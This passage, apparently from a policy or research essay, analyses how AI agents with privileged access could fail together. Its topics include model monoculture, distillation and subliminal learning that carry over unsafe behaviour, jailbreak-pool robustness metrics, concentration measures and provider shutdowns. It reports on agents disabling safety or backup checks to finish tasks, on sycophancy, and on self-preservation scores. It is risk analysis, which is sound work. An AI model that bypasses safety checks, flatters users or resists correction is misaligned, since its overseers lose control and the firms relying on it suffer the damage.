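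In a simulation from the same paper, each firm ranked job applicants with a language model and interviewed the top quarter. If all the firms used the same model, three-quarters of the applicants would get no interview anywhere. When 20 firms each used a model picked at random, about 20 per cent got none. With 20 independent rankings, the share would be 0.75²⁰, or about 0.3 per cent. Using different models therefore helped a great deal, but their rankings were far from independent. Some of the 20 per cent may be people whom any competent recruiter would turn down.

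Ross, So and colleagues (2026), in *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems*, found no detectable effect of a shared provider on how similarly models trade (p = 0.39 with one measure of model capability and 0.28 with another). They gave seven models 64 trading scenarios that varied the gap between a share's price and its true value, recent price movements and analysts' views. Any sensible trader buys when the price is below the true value, so they removed the part of each model's orders that the gap explained and correlated the rest. These correlations were stronger between more capable models.

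Ross and colleagues infer that buying from more providers does not address the main cause of correlated failure. Their data can't support so strong a conclusion. Seven models make only 21 pairs, and the paper lists two models from each of four companies, so only about three of those pairs can have shared a provider. That sample is too small to detect an effect of the size that Kim and colleagues found, which wasn't statistically significant even among the 20 models in Kim and colleagues' hiring data. The two studies agree on capability, and that finding is probably more important here because firms will mostly want strong models for their privileged agents.

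The trading study also has a useful formula for what extra models can achieve. If the remainders of N agents each have variance σ² and an average correlation of ρ, the variance of their average is

(1 − ρ)σ² / N + ρσ²

Only the first term shrinks as N grows. Ross and colleagues measured a variance of 0.021 for a single model and a floor of 0.010, which implies a ρ of just under 0.5. By the formula, adding a second model would lower the variance to about 0.0155, half of the total reduction possible from adding models, and eight models would lower it to about 0.0114.

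Misleading information that reaches every agent can do more harm than this floor suggests. In a simulated market, the researchers gave all the agents commentary claiming that the stated true value was 25 to 30 per cent too high. When AI agents did all the trading, the average pricing error was five to seven times that of a market of random traders. Each market contained only one AI model, so the experiment doesn't test a mixture of models. But the commentary misled all three models tested, two from Anthropic and one from Google.

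Company names and capability scores are crude guides to which models will fail together. Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, tried to predict it from patterns in the models' writing. They collected 50 replies from each of 38 models to each of 100 open-ended prompts, and compared replies x and y by their normalised compression distance,

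NCD(x, y) = (C(xy) − min{C(x), C(y)}) / max{C(x), C(y)}

where C is a text's length after compression and xy is the two texts joined together. If x compresses to 400 bytes, y to 500 and the joined text to 700, the distance is 300/500, or 0.6. Texts with common patterns compress better together, which makes the distance smaller. The researchers repeated the measurement on scrambled replies and removed the part of the distance that came only from which characters a model uses.

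They then gave the same models questions from ten unrelated benchmarks. Pairs of models whose writing differed more failed together less often. The partial rank correlation, adjusted for capability and similarity of meaning, was −0.216 (95 per cent interval −0.309 to −0.122), and the association was negative on all ten benchmarks. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is the maximum, correlated failure was 0.167 among the pairs with the most similar writing and 0.086 among those with the least similar. Differences in what the replies meant barely predicted whether models failed together.

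A correlation of about −0.2 leaves most of the variation unexplained, and Tieman and Markou tested models without tools. The method is attractive because an insurer or a regulator could apply it to a closed model using only its replies.

### How much agreement to expect

All these results depend on how chance agreement is defined. *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (Jo, Garg and Raghavan, 2026) shows that a different definition can make much of the excess agreement disappear. Garg and Raghavan had earlier helped build the case for monoculture, Garg as a co-author of the study of 350 models and Raghavan through the hiring theorem with Kleinberg.

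In the simplest baseline, two independent models with accuracies p₁ and p₂ are both right or both wrong with probability

p₁p₂ + (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)

If two models are each right 80 per cent of the time, they should agree in this sense on 68 per cent of questions: 64 per cent where both are right and 4 per cent where both are wrong. Suppose that half of the questions are easy and both models always get them right. On the hard half, each is right 60 per cent of the time, independently of the other. Each model's accuracy is still 80 per cent, but they agree on all the easy questions and 52 per cent of the hard ones, which makes 76 per cent overall. An analyst who used the simple baseline would report 8 percentage points of excess agreement, even though the models have no connection.

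Jo and colleagues added question difficulty to the baseline for the same two leaderboards, using a method from educational testing that estimates each model's ability and each question's difficulty together. The excess correlations shrank sharply, and some became slightly negative.

However, the difficulty estimates come from the models' own answers. If every model in a sample has the same blind spot, the questions they all miss because of it just look hard. When the researchers fitted their baseline to OpenAI's models alone, those models seemed uncorrelated, but the correlation appeared as they added models from other companies. They conclude that there is some monoculture in the Hugging Face data, where models cluster by developer and family. They draw no conclusion about Helm because its models may be too alike to tell.

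The 60 per cent figure has a similar weakness, because it depends on the assumption that all wrong answers are equally tempting. If one of three wrong answers attracts 70 per cent of mistakes and the others 15 per cent each, two independent models that both err will agree 0.7² + 2 × 0.15² = 53.5 per cent of the time. Tieman and Markou corrected for this by using the other 36 models to estimate how tempting each wrong answer was, and still found excess agreement. However, their correction would hide any weakness shared by all 38 models.

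In the worked example, both models are wrong on 8 per cent of questions, twice what the simple baseline predicts. For the 400 firms, a backup model fails just as often whichever side of the dispute is right, but the cause affects what anyone can do about it. If the questions are simply hard, changing models won't help, but if the models share a blind spot, a model with different training might.

### Distillation as a carrier

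One reason models grow alike is distillation, in which a developer trains one model on the outputs of another. Developers routinely do this with their own models to make cheaper versions. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), Anthropic accused three Chinese developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of distilling Claude without permission, through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts and more than 16 million exchanges. The main targets were coding, tool use and agentic reasoning, which a privileged agent needs. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax moved nearly half of its traffic to that model within 24 hours.

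Anthropic competes with these companies and uses the episode to argue for export controls, so its account warrants some caution. Other reporting is consistent with it. AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026) carries a Reuters review of more than 300 Chinese papers, patents and other documents, which describe increasingly sophisticated uses of American models' output. The Information's *OpenAI’s Astra Model Becomes Top Distillation Target for China’s AI Labs* also names DeepSeek and Moonshot, in connection with GPT-6 Astra.

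Distillation can pass a model's behaviour to other models that its developer can't correct. Anthropic can change Claude for all its customers and close suspicious accounts, but it can't change what another company's model has already learned from Claude's outputs. If that company publishes the model's weights, anyone can copy the behaviour along with them. The behaviour may also pass through several companies. Moonshot, which allegedly trained on Claude's outputs, publishes the Kimi models, and Cursor built Composer 2 on one of them. Anthropic does not say which Kimi models benefited, so it is unclear whether any of Claude's behaviour reached Cursor's customers this way. Still, a firm that uses both Claude and Composer 2 may have less variety than it would get from two independently developed models.

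Visible habits are the most obvious things a teacher model passes on to its student. If the teacher's transcripts show it skipping a check, the student learns to skip it too. Safeguards may pass on less easily. Anthropic thinks illicitly distilled models are unlikely to keep them, presumably because a developer that wants coding skill has little reason to collect refusals.

Even if a developer filters bad habits out of the transcripts, a student model may still pick them up through subliminal learning, in which a student acquires a trait from data that seems unrelated to it. *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (Feng, Springer et al., 2026) describes the standard experiment. Researchers instruct a teacher model to love owls and have it continue lists of numbers. They discard any reply that contains something other than numbers, train a student on the rest, and find that the student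 often names the owl as its favourite animal.

The size of the effect depends on how the student is trained. With 25,800 number lists from a teacher model that favoured cats, a student named the cat 87 per cent of the time when training adjusted only a small add-on to the model (low-rank adaptation, or LoRA), and 3 per cent when it adjusted all the weights. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) attributes the effect to LoRA. Feng and colleagues reject this, because other restraints on training also strengthened the effect, and adjusting all the weights produced it too when there was far more data.

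In the standard subliminal learning experiment, the teacher and student start from the same base model, which rival developers' models generally don't. Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, tested small models with and without a common origin. When teacher and student were the same Pythia model, 97 per cent of students favoured the teacher's animal more than any control student did, with a median gain in probability of 35.3 points. When one was Pythia and the other was OLMo, which has a different architecture, only 14 per cent did, with a median gain of 2.5 points. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) proposes that the trait corresponds to a direction in the teacher's internal activity, and that the teacher's data pushes the student in that direction. On this account, part of the direction is specific to the teacher's model,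 so the push works less reliably on a different one.

Hidden transfer is therefore probably a smaller worry between rival companies than within one company. A provider may distil a large model into a cheaper one with the same base, and may then offer both to customers under one product name.

*Subliminal Transfer of Unsafe Behaviors in AI Agent Distillation* (2026) comes closest to the case of privileged agents. Training on filtered data from an unsafe teacher raised the student's rate of unsafe behaviour by 34.3 points in one setting. In another, where the agent's tool calls were executed, the rate was 20.0 points higher than in a control. The results varied widely between training runs. A teacher trained to be unsafe only after a trigger did not pass on that behaviour, but the training had instilled it only weakly in the teacher itself. It is still unknown whether a disposition like the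 one in the 400-firm example can spread this way.

### Counting the inputs that break a pool

If distillation spreads weaknesses, a few attacks should break a whole group of distilled models. In *Exposing Vulnerability Monoculture Through Systemic Adversarial Robustness*, Elmecker-Plakolm, Szpruch and colleagues (2026) propose measuring this with systemic adversarial robustness. This is the smallest number of distinct inputs that together break a target fraction of a pool of models, divided by the number of models in the pool. A model counts as broken if at least one of the inputs makes it fail.

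In a pool of six models, one input might break models 1 to 4 and another might break models 4 to 6, while no single input breaks all six. Two inputs are then enough to break the whole pool, so its score is 2/6, or about 0.33. If the target is only half of the pool, the first input is enough and the score is 1/6. If every model needed its own input, the score for the whole pool would be 6/6. A low score means the models share weaknesses.

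The researchers estimated how many inputs it took to make every model in a pool comply with a harmful request, averaged over 100 requests. They then trained all the models on outputs from DeepSeek-R1 and measured again, and did the same with outputs from Claude Opus 4.6.

| Pool | Original models | After training on DeepSeek-R1 | After further training on Claude Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six models | 3.258 | 3.072 | 1.728 |
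| Eight models | 5.408 | 4.072 | 3.824 |

Over the two rounds, the score fell from 0.54 to 0.29 in the six-model pool and from 0.68 to 0.48 in the eight-model pool. Most of the fall came with Opus as the teacher in the six-model pool and with DeepSeek-R1 in the eight-model pool, so neither teacher was consistently worse.

All of these figures are upper estimates, since a better search might find a smaller set of inputs. Comparing the same pool before and after training also can't separate the effect of a common teacher from that of further training in general, which can weaken safeguards on its own. Separating them would require training each model on a different teacher. The paper lists the six parents of its DeepSeek pool as base models without safety training. Such models often follow instructions poorly, so part of the change may be that they learned to answer requests of any kind.

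Two smaller experiments make the common-teacher explanation more plausible. In a pool of ten small language models, training on DeepSeek-R1's outputs cut the systemic score, for a target of 85 per cent of the pool, by 15.0 per cent, but the models' individual robustness by only 5.3 per cent. In the other experiment, after 20 handwritten-digit classifiers were trained on one teacher's labels, far fewer inputs were enough to break most of the pool, although each classifier remained about as hard to break individually.

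### From wrong answers to misaligned actions

Correlated errors on tests are only indirect evidence that agents will misbehave together. A wrong answer usually means a model lacks some knowledge or has reasoned badly, but an agent that switches off a safety check may be able to state the rule it is breaking. Two models could easily have the same gaps in chemistry and still respond quite differently when a safety check blocks their work.

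Models' dispositions might be less alike than their test errors, because dispositions depend heavily on the last stages of training, where each company has its own rules and methods. But they might also be more alike, because distillation often copies agents' behaviour in particular, and because developers everywhere reward agents for finishing tasks, which could teach all of them to get round obstacles. Test scores don't show which effect is stronger.

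Even among tests of behaviour, one result may be a poor guide to another. *Pressure Reveals Character* (2026) evaluated closed and open-weight models on 37 behaviours and found a general factor behind the scores, but models that behaved better overall tended to score worse on self-preservation. The paper leaves to future work whether such scores predict incidents in real use.

Models are also more likely to agree on a multiple-choice test, where they all get the same question and a short list of answers, than when they work as agents with different files and instructions. But agents can cause problems at the same time without making the same mistake. If one firm's agent deletes a backup and another's overwrites a live database, a measure of identical wrong answers would miss this, even though both firms need help on the same day.

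A more direct test would put agents from many developers through the same scenarios, such as one where a backup check fails and the agent has the rights to disable it, and record which agents do damage in which scenarios. Suppose two models each do damage in 10 of 100 scenarios. If their failures were independent, they would overlap in about one scenario. If they overlapped in six, ρ would be (0.06 − 0.01) / 0.09, or about 0.56, and the chance that all 400 firms fail in the opening example would be 6 per cent. The baseline problem would apply here too, because some scenarios may lead every agent to do damage, whoever trained it.

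## Measuring how many privileged footholds one model holds

In the examples so far, every firm had one foothold and all footholds were equally dangerous. Real footholds vary a great deal. An agent that can issue $50 refunds and an agent with administrator rights over a payments database both have privileged access, but losing control of the database agent would harm a bank more.

To allow for this, give each foothold i a weight wᵢ that reflects how much harm an agent could do with it. A model's access-weighted share is the fraction of the total weight that rests on it:

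s(m) = (sum of wᵢ over footholds that run on model m) / (sum of wᵢ over all footholds)

Suppose one model runs 90 refund agents with a weight of 1 each, and another runs 10 database agents with a weight of 30 each. The refund model has 90 per cent of the footholds but only 90/390, or about 23 per cent, of the access.

Choosing how to weight each foothold is the hard part. One option is to use the loss a firm would expect if the agent misused its rights for a day. The weight should also cover access the agent could gain on its own, since an agent that can read a password store effectively holds every password in it. There is no agreed scale, so an analyst should try several and see whether the ranking of models changes.

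A concentration index summarises all the shares in one number, their sum of squares:

H = s₁² + s₂² + s₃² + …

Economists use the Herfindahl-Hirschman index to measure how far a few firms dominate a market. Applied to privileged access, the index is 1 if one model holds all the access and close to 0 if thousands of models hold a little each. It also equals the chance that two randomly chosen units of access are held by the same model.

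Squaring the shares suits this problem because the resulting index, H, measures how much failures bunch together, which is what made 400 simultaneous failures worse than four a week. Suppose each model has a probability p of a fault that hits all its footholds at once, and that the models fail independently. The expected fraction of access hit is p however the access is distributed, but the variance of that fraction is p(1 − p)H. If different models' failures have a correlation of ρ, then H + ρ(1 − H) replaces H, so weaknesses shared between developers raise the variance as extra concentration would.

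The index can't tell anyone how far a particular fault spreads, because a provider runs several versions and an open model has many derivatives. Effective reach covers this:

R = W₁q₁ + W₂q₂ + W₃q₃ + …

Here W is the total weight of the footholds on each version or derivative, and q is the probability that the version or derivative has the fault. For exact copies of the faulty model weights, q is 1. For a fine-tuned version, q is the probability that the fault survived the fine-tuning.

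### A worked case with 1,000 footholds

Take an invented economy with 1,000 footholds of equal weight. Three API providers hold 30, 20 and 10 per cent of them, and three families of open models hold 25, 10 and 5 per cent. The index is

0.30² + 0.20² + 0.10² + 0.25² + 0.10² + 0.05² = 0.215

This is about as concentrated as an economy that splits its access evenly among four or five models. If each provider or family independently has a 10 per cent chance of failing when a trigger arrives, the average is 100 failures, with a standard deviation of 139. A single model with all the access would give the same average but a standard deviation of 300. If the six models' failures had a correlation of 0.2, the standard deviation would be 183.

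The largest API provider has 300 footholds and the largest open family has 250, but a single fault can have the same effective reach in both. Two thirds of the provider's footholds run one version, so a fault found only in that version reaches 200. Half of the open family's footholds run exact copies of the base model, and the other half run derivatives that inherit a fault in the base model with a probability of 0.6. The effective reach of such a fault is 125 + 0.6 × 125 = 200.

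A mistaken change to the provider's central channel can reach all 300 of its footholds, whatever version they run, while the open family has no such channel.

The tie at 200 depends on the numbers chosen, and the 0.6 is especially uncertain. Most of Tan's jailbreaks carried over to fine-tuned versions, but Zhan's ordinary backdoors rarely survived a developer's training. The table shows the effect of changing one assumption at a time.

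| Change to the example | Fault in the provider's main version | Fault in the open base model | Fault in the provider's central channel |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 200 | 200 | 300 |
| Derivatives inherit the fault with probability 0.2 | 200 | 150 | 300 |
| Derivatives inherit the fault with probability 0.9 | 200 | 237.5 | 300 |
| 90 per cent of the provider's footholds run its main version | 270 | 200 | 300 |
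| The provider's other versions have the fault with probability 0.5 | 250 | 200 | 300 |
| A third of the provider's footholds run through a cloud company with separate filters | 200 | 200 | 200 |
| Each open-model foothold has twice the weight of an API one | 200 | 400 | 300 |

If v is the fraction of the provider's footholds on the faulty version and q the inheritance probability, the two model faults have equal reach when

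q = 2.4v − 1

When v is two thirds, this gives a threshold of 0.6 for q, as in the example. If half of the provider's footholds ran the faulty version, the open family would have the larger reach for any q above 0.2. Once v passes about 0.83, the open family can't have the larger reach, because even perfect inheritance gives it a reach of only 250.

For the same reason, the open family's reach can't exceed that of a fault in the central channel at any inheritance rate, unless footholds are weighted unequally. If an open-model foothold is on average more than 1.5 times as sensitive as an API one, a fault in the open base model does the most damage of the three. This could happen if firms keep their most sensitive work on their own machines to stop the data from leaving. But firms might just as plausibly give the most demanding work, and the widest rights, to the strongest closed models.

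Effective reach is an average, and the spread around it depends on whether the footholds run their own derivatives or share one. If each of the 125 derivative footholds runs its own fine-tune and they inherit the fault independently, the fault will nearly always reach close to 200 footholds in total. If all 125 run the same popular derivative, the fault has a 60 per cent chance of reaching 250 footholds and otherwise reaches 125.

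The index also depends on what counts as one model. If the provider's remaining 100 footholds all run one older version, then counting each version and each open derivative in the largest family as a separate model lowers the index from 0.215 to about 0.13, although nothing about the economy has changed. Grouping models by company overstates the risk from a fault in one version, but treating each exact set of weights as its own model misses faults that versions share.

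### Downloads of open models

It is difficult to fill in these formulas with real numbers. For open models, the most detailed public figures are downloads from Hugging Face. *The ATOM Report* (Lambert and Brand, 2026) tracked about 1,500 open language models and found that Alibaba's Qwen family had 153.6 million downloads in February 2026, compared with 71.2 million for eight other leading builders combined. Qwen therefore had 68 per cent of the nine builders' downloads, which implies a concentration index of at least 0.48 among them.

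The gap may be unusually wide because Alibaba released Qwen3.5 that month. In December 2025, the figures were 87.5 million for Qwen and 61.3 million for the other eight builders. Those eight don't include Google, a large publisher of open models.

Later reports still show Qwen well ahead, but they can overstate its lead. Fortune (2026) compared Qwen's more than 3 billion downloads in six months with 418 million for Google and 227 million for Meta in 2026. The Qwen figure came from Alibaba, while the other two came from Hugging Face. On Hugging Face alone, Qwen had about 2.045 billion downloads in 2026, according to CCPIT's *Alibaba's Qwen becomes world's most downloaded open AI model* (2026). That puts its lead over Google at about five to one, rather than the seven to one that Fortune's figures suggest.

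Download counts are a poor guide to privileged access. In Lambert and Brand's data, any request to the server that holds a model's files counts as a download. An automated software test that fetches a small model every night adds 365 downloads a year, while a bank that downloads a model once and copies it to 500 machines adds one.

Most downloads are also of models too small to be likely choices for running a database. Models with fewer than 10 billion weights make up about three quarters of downloads. In February 2026, six small Qwen3 models had 32.9 million downloads, about as many as all the models from six rival organisations combined, including OpenAI and Mistral. Among models with more than 250 billion weights, DeepSeek leads with 47 per cent of downloads. By May 2026, the small Qwen3-VL-2B had 206.8 million downloads. Kimi K2.5 had 11.7 million, but Cursor built Composer 2 on it, and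 Composer 2 can run shell commands on its users' machines.

Usage figures rank the developers differently again. OpenRouter, a platform that gives software developers access to hundreds of models, supplied Lambert and Brand with monthly token counts for its ten most-used open models. In January 2026, DeepSeek had 31.1 per cent of these tokens and Xiaomi had 27.2 per cent, although Xiaomi had released its model only the month before. Meta had none, although it ranked second in cumulative downloads, with 476 million.

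Lambert and Brand write that the available usage data correlate strongly with downloads. This seems right for countries, since Chinese models lead on both measures, but Meta's case makes it much less convincing for individual developers. This matters because faults arise in particular developers' models.

### Concentration over time

In *Economies of Open Intelligence*, Longpre, Akiki and colleagues (2025) measured how the concentration of open models changed between June 2020 and August 2025, using data on 851,000 models and 2.2 billion downloads. To remove automatic traffic, they counted at most one download of a model per user per day. For many results, they also excluded downloads of models more than a year old, because outdated software keeps fetching models that nobody uses.

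The concentration of downloads fell steeply after 2022 and began to rise again in 2025, whether measured by model, developer or country. Before late 2022, Google, Meta and OpenAI together had 40 to 60 per cent of downloads. Then the image generator Stable Diffusion appeared, and thousands of volunteers published their own adaptations of it. The share of downloads going to developers outside the top 20 rose from about 20 per cent to more than 50. DeepSeek and Qwen drove the reversal in 2025, and together had 14 per cent of downloads in the year to August.

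This history may be poor evidence about agents. In the sample the researchers' annotators classified by hand, text generators made up only about a fifth of downloads in 2025. Much of the rest went to models that generate images, process speech or sort text into categories, and few people would give those models privileged access.

Longpre and colleagues also had to decide whom to credit when someone downloads a derivative. As a measure of effective reach, crediting the base model's developer assumes that derivatives inherit everything, while crediting only the derivative's publisher assumes that they inherit nothing. The choice matters a lot. When publishers got the credit, lmstudio-community, a group that repackages other developers' models to run more efficiently, led the year to August 2025 with 16.4 per cent of downloads, ahead of DeepSeek with 9.6 and Qwen with 4.6.

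Even the number of derivatives is uncertain. Alibaba says Qwen has more than 300,000, while a Hugging Face report quoted by Constellation Research counted 151,448 on Hugging Face's own site. Neither figure measures how many are in use.

Hugging Face (2026) reported that the 200 most popular models, or 0.01 per cent of the total, receive 49.6 per cent of all downloads. The figure of 200 may be a mistake, because Longpre and colleagues, several of whom work at Hugging Face, give the same percentage for 2,875 models, found by taking the top 200 in each of 265 weeks. Those 2,875 models are still only about a third of 1 per cent of the models they studied.

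### Customers and spending

API providers don't publish download counts, so analysts look at who pays them. Ramp, which handles business expenses, can see which of its American customers buy AI. *New Fronts in the AI Trade Part 1* (Kharazian, 2026) reports that in October 2026, 44.8 per cent of them paid Anthropic, 40.6 per cent paid OpenAI and 6.3 per cent paid SpaceXAI.

Many businesses pay more than one provider, so these percentages overlap. Of the businesses, 56.8 per cent paid for any AI, so at least 28.6 per cent paid both Anthropic and OpenAI. In an earlier post, *Anthropic's breakout month*, Kharazian put the overlap at 16 per cent, up from 8 per cent the year before. One explanation in that post is that engineers prefer one model while the sales team uses another. In such a firm, the engineers' model may hold all the privileged access, but a count of customers includes the firm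 once for each provider.

Shares of spending add up to 100 per cent, and they show an increasingly concentrated market. Menlo Ventures' *2026* (2026) estimates that Anthropic receives 55 per cent of what enterprises spend on model APIs, OpenAI 31 per cent and Google 9 per cent. A year earlier, the shares were 40, 27 and 21 per cent. Adding the squares of each year's shares gives a concentration index of about 0.41, up from about 0.28. Menlo Ventures is an investor in Anthropic, and a survey by another venture capital firm, a16z, apparently from around the start of 2026, put OpenAI first with about 56 per cent of enterprises' spending on AI models. The two firms probably counted different kinds of purchase, but the choice between their figures changes which provider is the biggest in the worked example.

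More fundamentally, spending measures how much work firms buy, and an agent with dangerous access can cost little. An agent that checks one backup each night may cost a few dollars a month and hold credentials for all of a firm's systems. Kharazian reports that 1 per cent of businesses, mostly venture-backed companies in technology, finance and technical services, provide 80 per cent of OpenAI's and Anthropic's revenue. The median firm on Ramp spends $16.32 per employee a month. A water company with a modest AI budget would barely affect any provider's share of revenue, even if its agent could change the settings of live pumps.

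Spending broken down by purpose is a somewhat better proxy for access. Engineering teams, which are the most likely to have production credentials, accounted for 72 per cent of the October spending that Ramp could assign to a department. Customer support accounted for 13.3 per cent, up from 0.8 per cent in June. Menlo Ventures estimates the market for coding applications at $34 billion, of which $24 billion, or 71 per cent, goes to the AI labs' own coding agents. This is probably the best available hint that a few API providers hold much of the privileged access in software engineering, but it doesn't distinguish an agent that drafts code for a person to review from one that can change the live system.

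### Open models' share, from 4 to 31 per cent

Knowing what fraction of access runs on open weights would help compare the two arrangements. Published figures for open models' share of business use vary widely, depending on what they count. The table also includes the share of Chinese models on OpenRouter, which Open Source For You reported in *Alibaba’s Qwen Surpasses 3 Billion Downloads Globally*, because many of the leading open models are Chinese.

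| What the figure counts | Share | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Enterprise spending on AI, 2026 | 4% | Menlo Ventures |
| Businesses on Ramp that buy AI, August 2026 | 6.4% | Ramp |
| Enterprise usage, 2026 | 19% | Menlo Ventures |
| Tokens sent to models hosted by Databricks, November 2026 | 30.9% | Databricks |
| Tokens on OpenRouter, 3–9 August 2026 (Chinese models, open or closed) | 50% | Open Source For You |

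Price explains much of the difference between Menlo Ventures' two figures. If both cover the same market, a unit of usage on an open model costs less than a fifth of what it costs on a closed one. Revenue therefore understates how much open models are used, and it leaves out usage by firms that download free weights and run them on their own computers.

The 6.4 per cent figure in Ramp's *Cracks in the AI Thesis Part 2* could be too high or too low. Ramp can't see directly which models a business uses, so it counts payments to routing platforms, which sell access to many models. These platforms also sell closed models, so Ramp thinks the true number is probably lower. But the method would miss firms that run downloaded weights without a routing platform, as Airbnb does.

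Databricks measures traffic through its gateway, software that thousands of enterprises use to send requests to different models. *Open-Weight AI Model Use Quadrupled in Enterprises* (Blake, 2026) reports that open models' share of tokens rose from 7.3 per cent in July 2026 to 30.9 per cent in November. The comparison covers only models that Databricks hosts, so it leaves out requests that the gateway passes to outside providers. A customer that moved its Claude traffic from Databricks to Anthropic would raise the open share without using open models any more than before.

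Token counts probably overstate how much access cheap models have, because firms give them bulk work. According to Bot Mutiny, one of Airbnb's fine-tuned models summarises roughly 250,000 support cases and calls a day. That takes many tokens, but a model that only writes summaries doesn't need permission to change anything. An agent that resets administrator passwords does need it, yet might use fewer tokens in a year than the summariser uses in an hour.

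Gateway data could be more useful for estimating what fraction of a provider's customers run its main version, which the worked example set at two thirds. Databricks divides its Anthropic traffic among six named models and a group of older ones, and does the same for OpenAI. The data would be better still if the gateway recorded which requests came from agents with privileged credentials.

### Use that nobody can count

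In a joint report published in November 2026, the House Homeland Security Committee and the Select Committee on China found that American businesses already use Chinese open-weight models widely. They also found that much of this use is hard to track because firms can download the weights without dealing with the developer, as Airbnb and DoorDash did. According to Bot Mutiny, the committees also cite a figure showing that Chinese models made up 41 per cent of downloads over the preceding year from the leading site for open models.

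That percentage depends heavily on the method. Longpre and colleagues found a Chinese share of 17.1 per cent for the year to August 2025, in data that included image and speech models. In Lambert and Brand's data, which cover only language models, Chinese developers had 56 per cent of cumulative downloads by March 2026. None of the three figures measures what share of American companies use a Chinese model, or what they use it for.

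For that, the committees relied on companies' own accounts. In April 2026 they wrote to Airbnb and to Anysphere, which makes Cursor, and they later examined DoorDash. DoorDash told them that its engineers had downloaded or evaluated models from at least six Chinese developers. *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026) lists the three companies' uses as customer assistance, coding and taking inventory. Of these, coding is the most likely to involve rights over live systems.

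Three companies are enough to show that such use exists and that outsiders can easily miss it, but too few to show how common it is. The committees themselves call the cases illustrative. The chairmen also want the United States to build a competing supply of open models, so they have a reason to stress how far the Chinese ones have spread. Still, the claim that use is hard to track is convincing on its own, because it follows from how downloading works.

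Hidden derivatives make open families look smaller than they are. In the worked example, suppose 100 of the largest family's 125 derivative footholds are inside commercial products like Cursor, and customers know only the product's name. A survey of those customers would find only 150 of the family's 250 footholds. It would put the family's share at 15 per cent and its effective reach at 125 + 0.6 × 25, or 140, instead of 200. The other 60 expected failures would occur in products that nobody had linked to the model.

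This is probably more common with large models than small ones. Interconnects' *8 plots that explain the state of open models* describes large open models as crucial for many American startups that want to fine-tune a strong model of their own. Each of these startups may need to download the base model only once.

### Data on privileged agents

None of these figures measures privileged access. Menlo Ventures comes closest to measuring agents in general, and estimates that they generate 80 per cent of all tokens on OpenRouter. That figure includes both an agent that searches the web for cheap flights and one that manages a hospital's user accounts. The House Homeland Security Committee's *Chairmen Garbarino, Moolenaar Continue Joint Investigation Into Security Risks* (2026) says the committees' inquiry does cover models in systems that can reach sensitive commercial or personal information.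 But its case studies describe particular companies, so they can't provide the total needed to calculate a share.

Calculating an access-weighted share requires knowing, for each foothold, what the agent's credentials allow it to do, which exact version of a model it runs, who hosts that version and, for a derivative, what the base model was. Much of this information exists, but different parties hold it. The deployer's login system records the credentials, and the host or gateway records the version. For an agent inside a commercial product, often only the product's maker knows the base model. The committees' proposed bill of materials would disclose the base model, but not the rights that customers give the model.

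A random sample of footholds is enough to estimate a model's share without a complete register. With a sample of 500 equally weighted footholds, the estimate for a model with a true share of 25 per cent would fall within about 4 percentage points of that figure 95 times out of 100. The margin would be wider if many of the footholds belonged to the same few firms, or if a handful carried most of the weight. Estimating effective reach would also require testing a sample of derivatives for the fault, since a family tree doesn't show which of them inherited it.

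The sample is hard to draw because nobody has a list of footholds. Cloud companies and cyber insurers might be able to assemble partial lists. Cloud companies manage many of the accounts that agents use, but they can't see agents on a customer's own machines. Insurers can ask about access before they sell a policy, but they hear only about the agents that their customers know they have.

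## Changing or stopping a model through its API provider

Nobody has a complete list of the agents that run on a given model and have privileged access, but an API provider can stop its model without one. If it shuts the model off centrally, the agents at all 400 firms stop working, including any that their owners have forgotten about.

Correcting a model served through an API takes several steps. Someone first has to notice the fault and decide it is serious enough to act on. The provider then changes the model's instructions or filters, installs different weights or shuts the model off, and its cloud partners do the same for their own customers. After that, deployers have to get their applications working again. In the cases on record, the technical change has often been the quickest step.

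### What the provider can see

The provider receives everything an agent's software sends to the model and everything the model returns. For a coding agent, this includes the commands the model proposes and the results of earlier ones. In the 400-firm example, each firm would see only its own agent switch off one backup check, while the provider could see similar commands across hundreds of customers on the same day, which is much stronger evidence that the model is at fault.

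To find such a pattern, the provider has to keep the data and search it. With Fable 5, Anthropic began to require 30-day retention of customer data so that it could investigate jailbreaks. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* describes this change as harmful to its relations with customers, presumably because many would rather it kept nothing. Privacy rules also limit what staff can look at. Clio, Anthropic's tool for studying how people use its products, shows only patterns above a minimum group size and gives employees no access to raw conversations. A tool like this might reveal a fault that appears at 400 firms but would probably miss one that appears at three.

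The traffic also omits a lot. The provider learns what a command did only if the agent's software reports it, and the provider usually can't tell what else the agent's credentials give access to. If the agent reaches the model through a cloud company, the provider may not have the logs.

OpenAI's correction of GPT-4o in April 2025 gives an idea of how long it takes to notice a change in behaviour. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), an update made the model, then the default in ChatGPT, sycophantic: it flattered users, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive actions. The company started the rollout on a Thursday, finished it on Friday and watched the early feedback for two days before the problem became clear on Sunday. Late that night, engineers removed much of the harm by changing the system prompt, the standing instructions that the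 model receives with every conversation. On Monday they began to restore the previous version, which took about 24 hours to do while keeping the service stable.

Users therefore had the faulty model for at least two days before the first fix and about four days before the full fix. OpenAI had a chance to catch the fault before launch. Some of its expert testers felt the model's behaviour was slightly off, but the automated evaluations looked good and the small group of users who tried the update liked it. None of the tests required for a launch measured sycophancy. OpenAI launched the update and later called that the wrong decision.

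The company thinks one cause was a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which can favour agreeable answers. User ratings are a poor way to detect a fault that users enjoy. Users might also give good ratings to an agent that switches off a safety check to finish a repair, until one of its repairs destroys data.

### The suspension of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

In June 2026, Anthropic had to shut off Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for everyone at short notice, having released them on 9 June. Both use the same underlying model, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was for general use, while Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to a small group of trusted partners for defensive cybersecurity.

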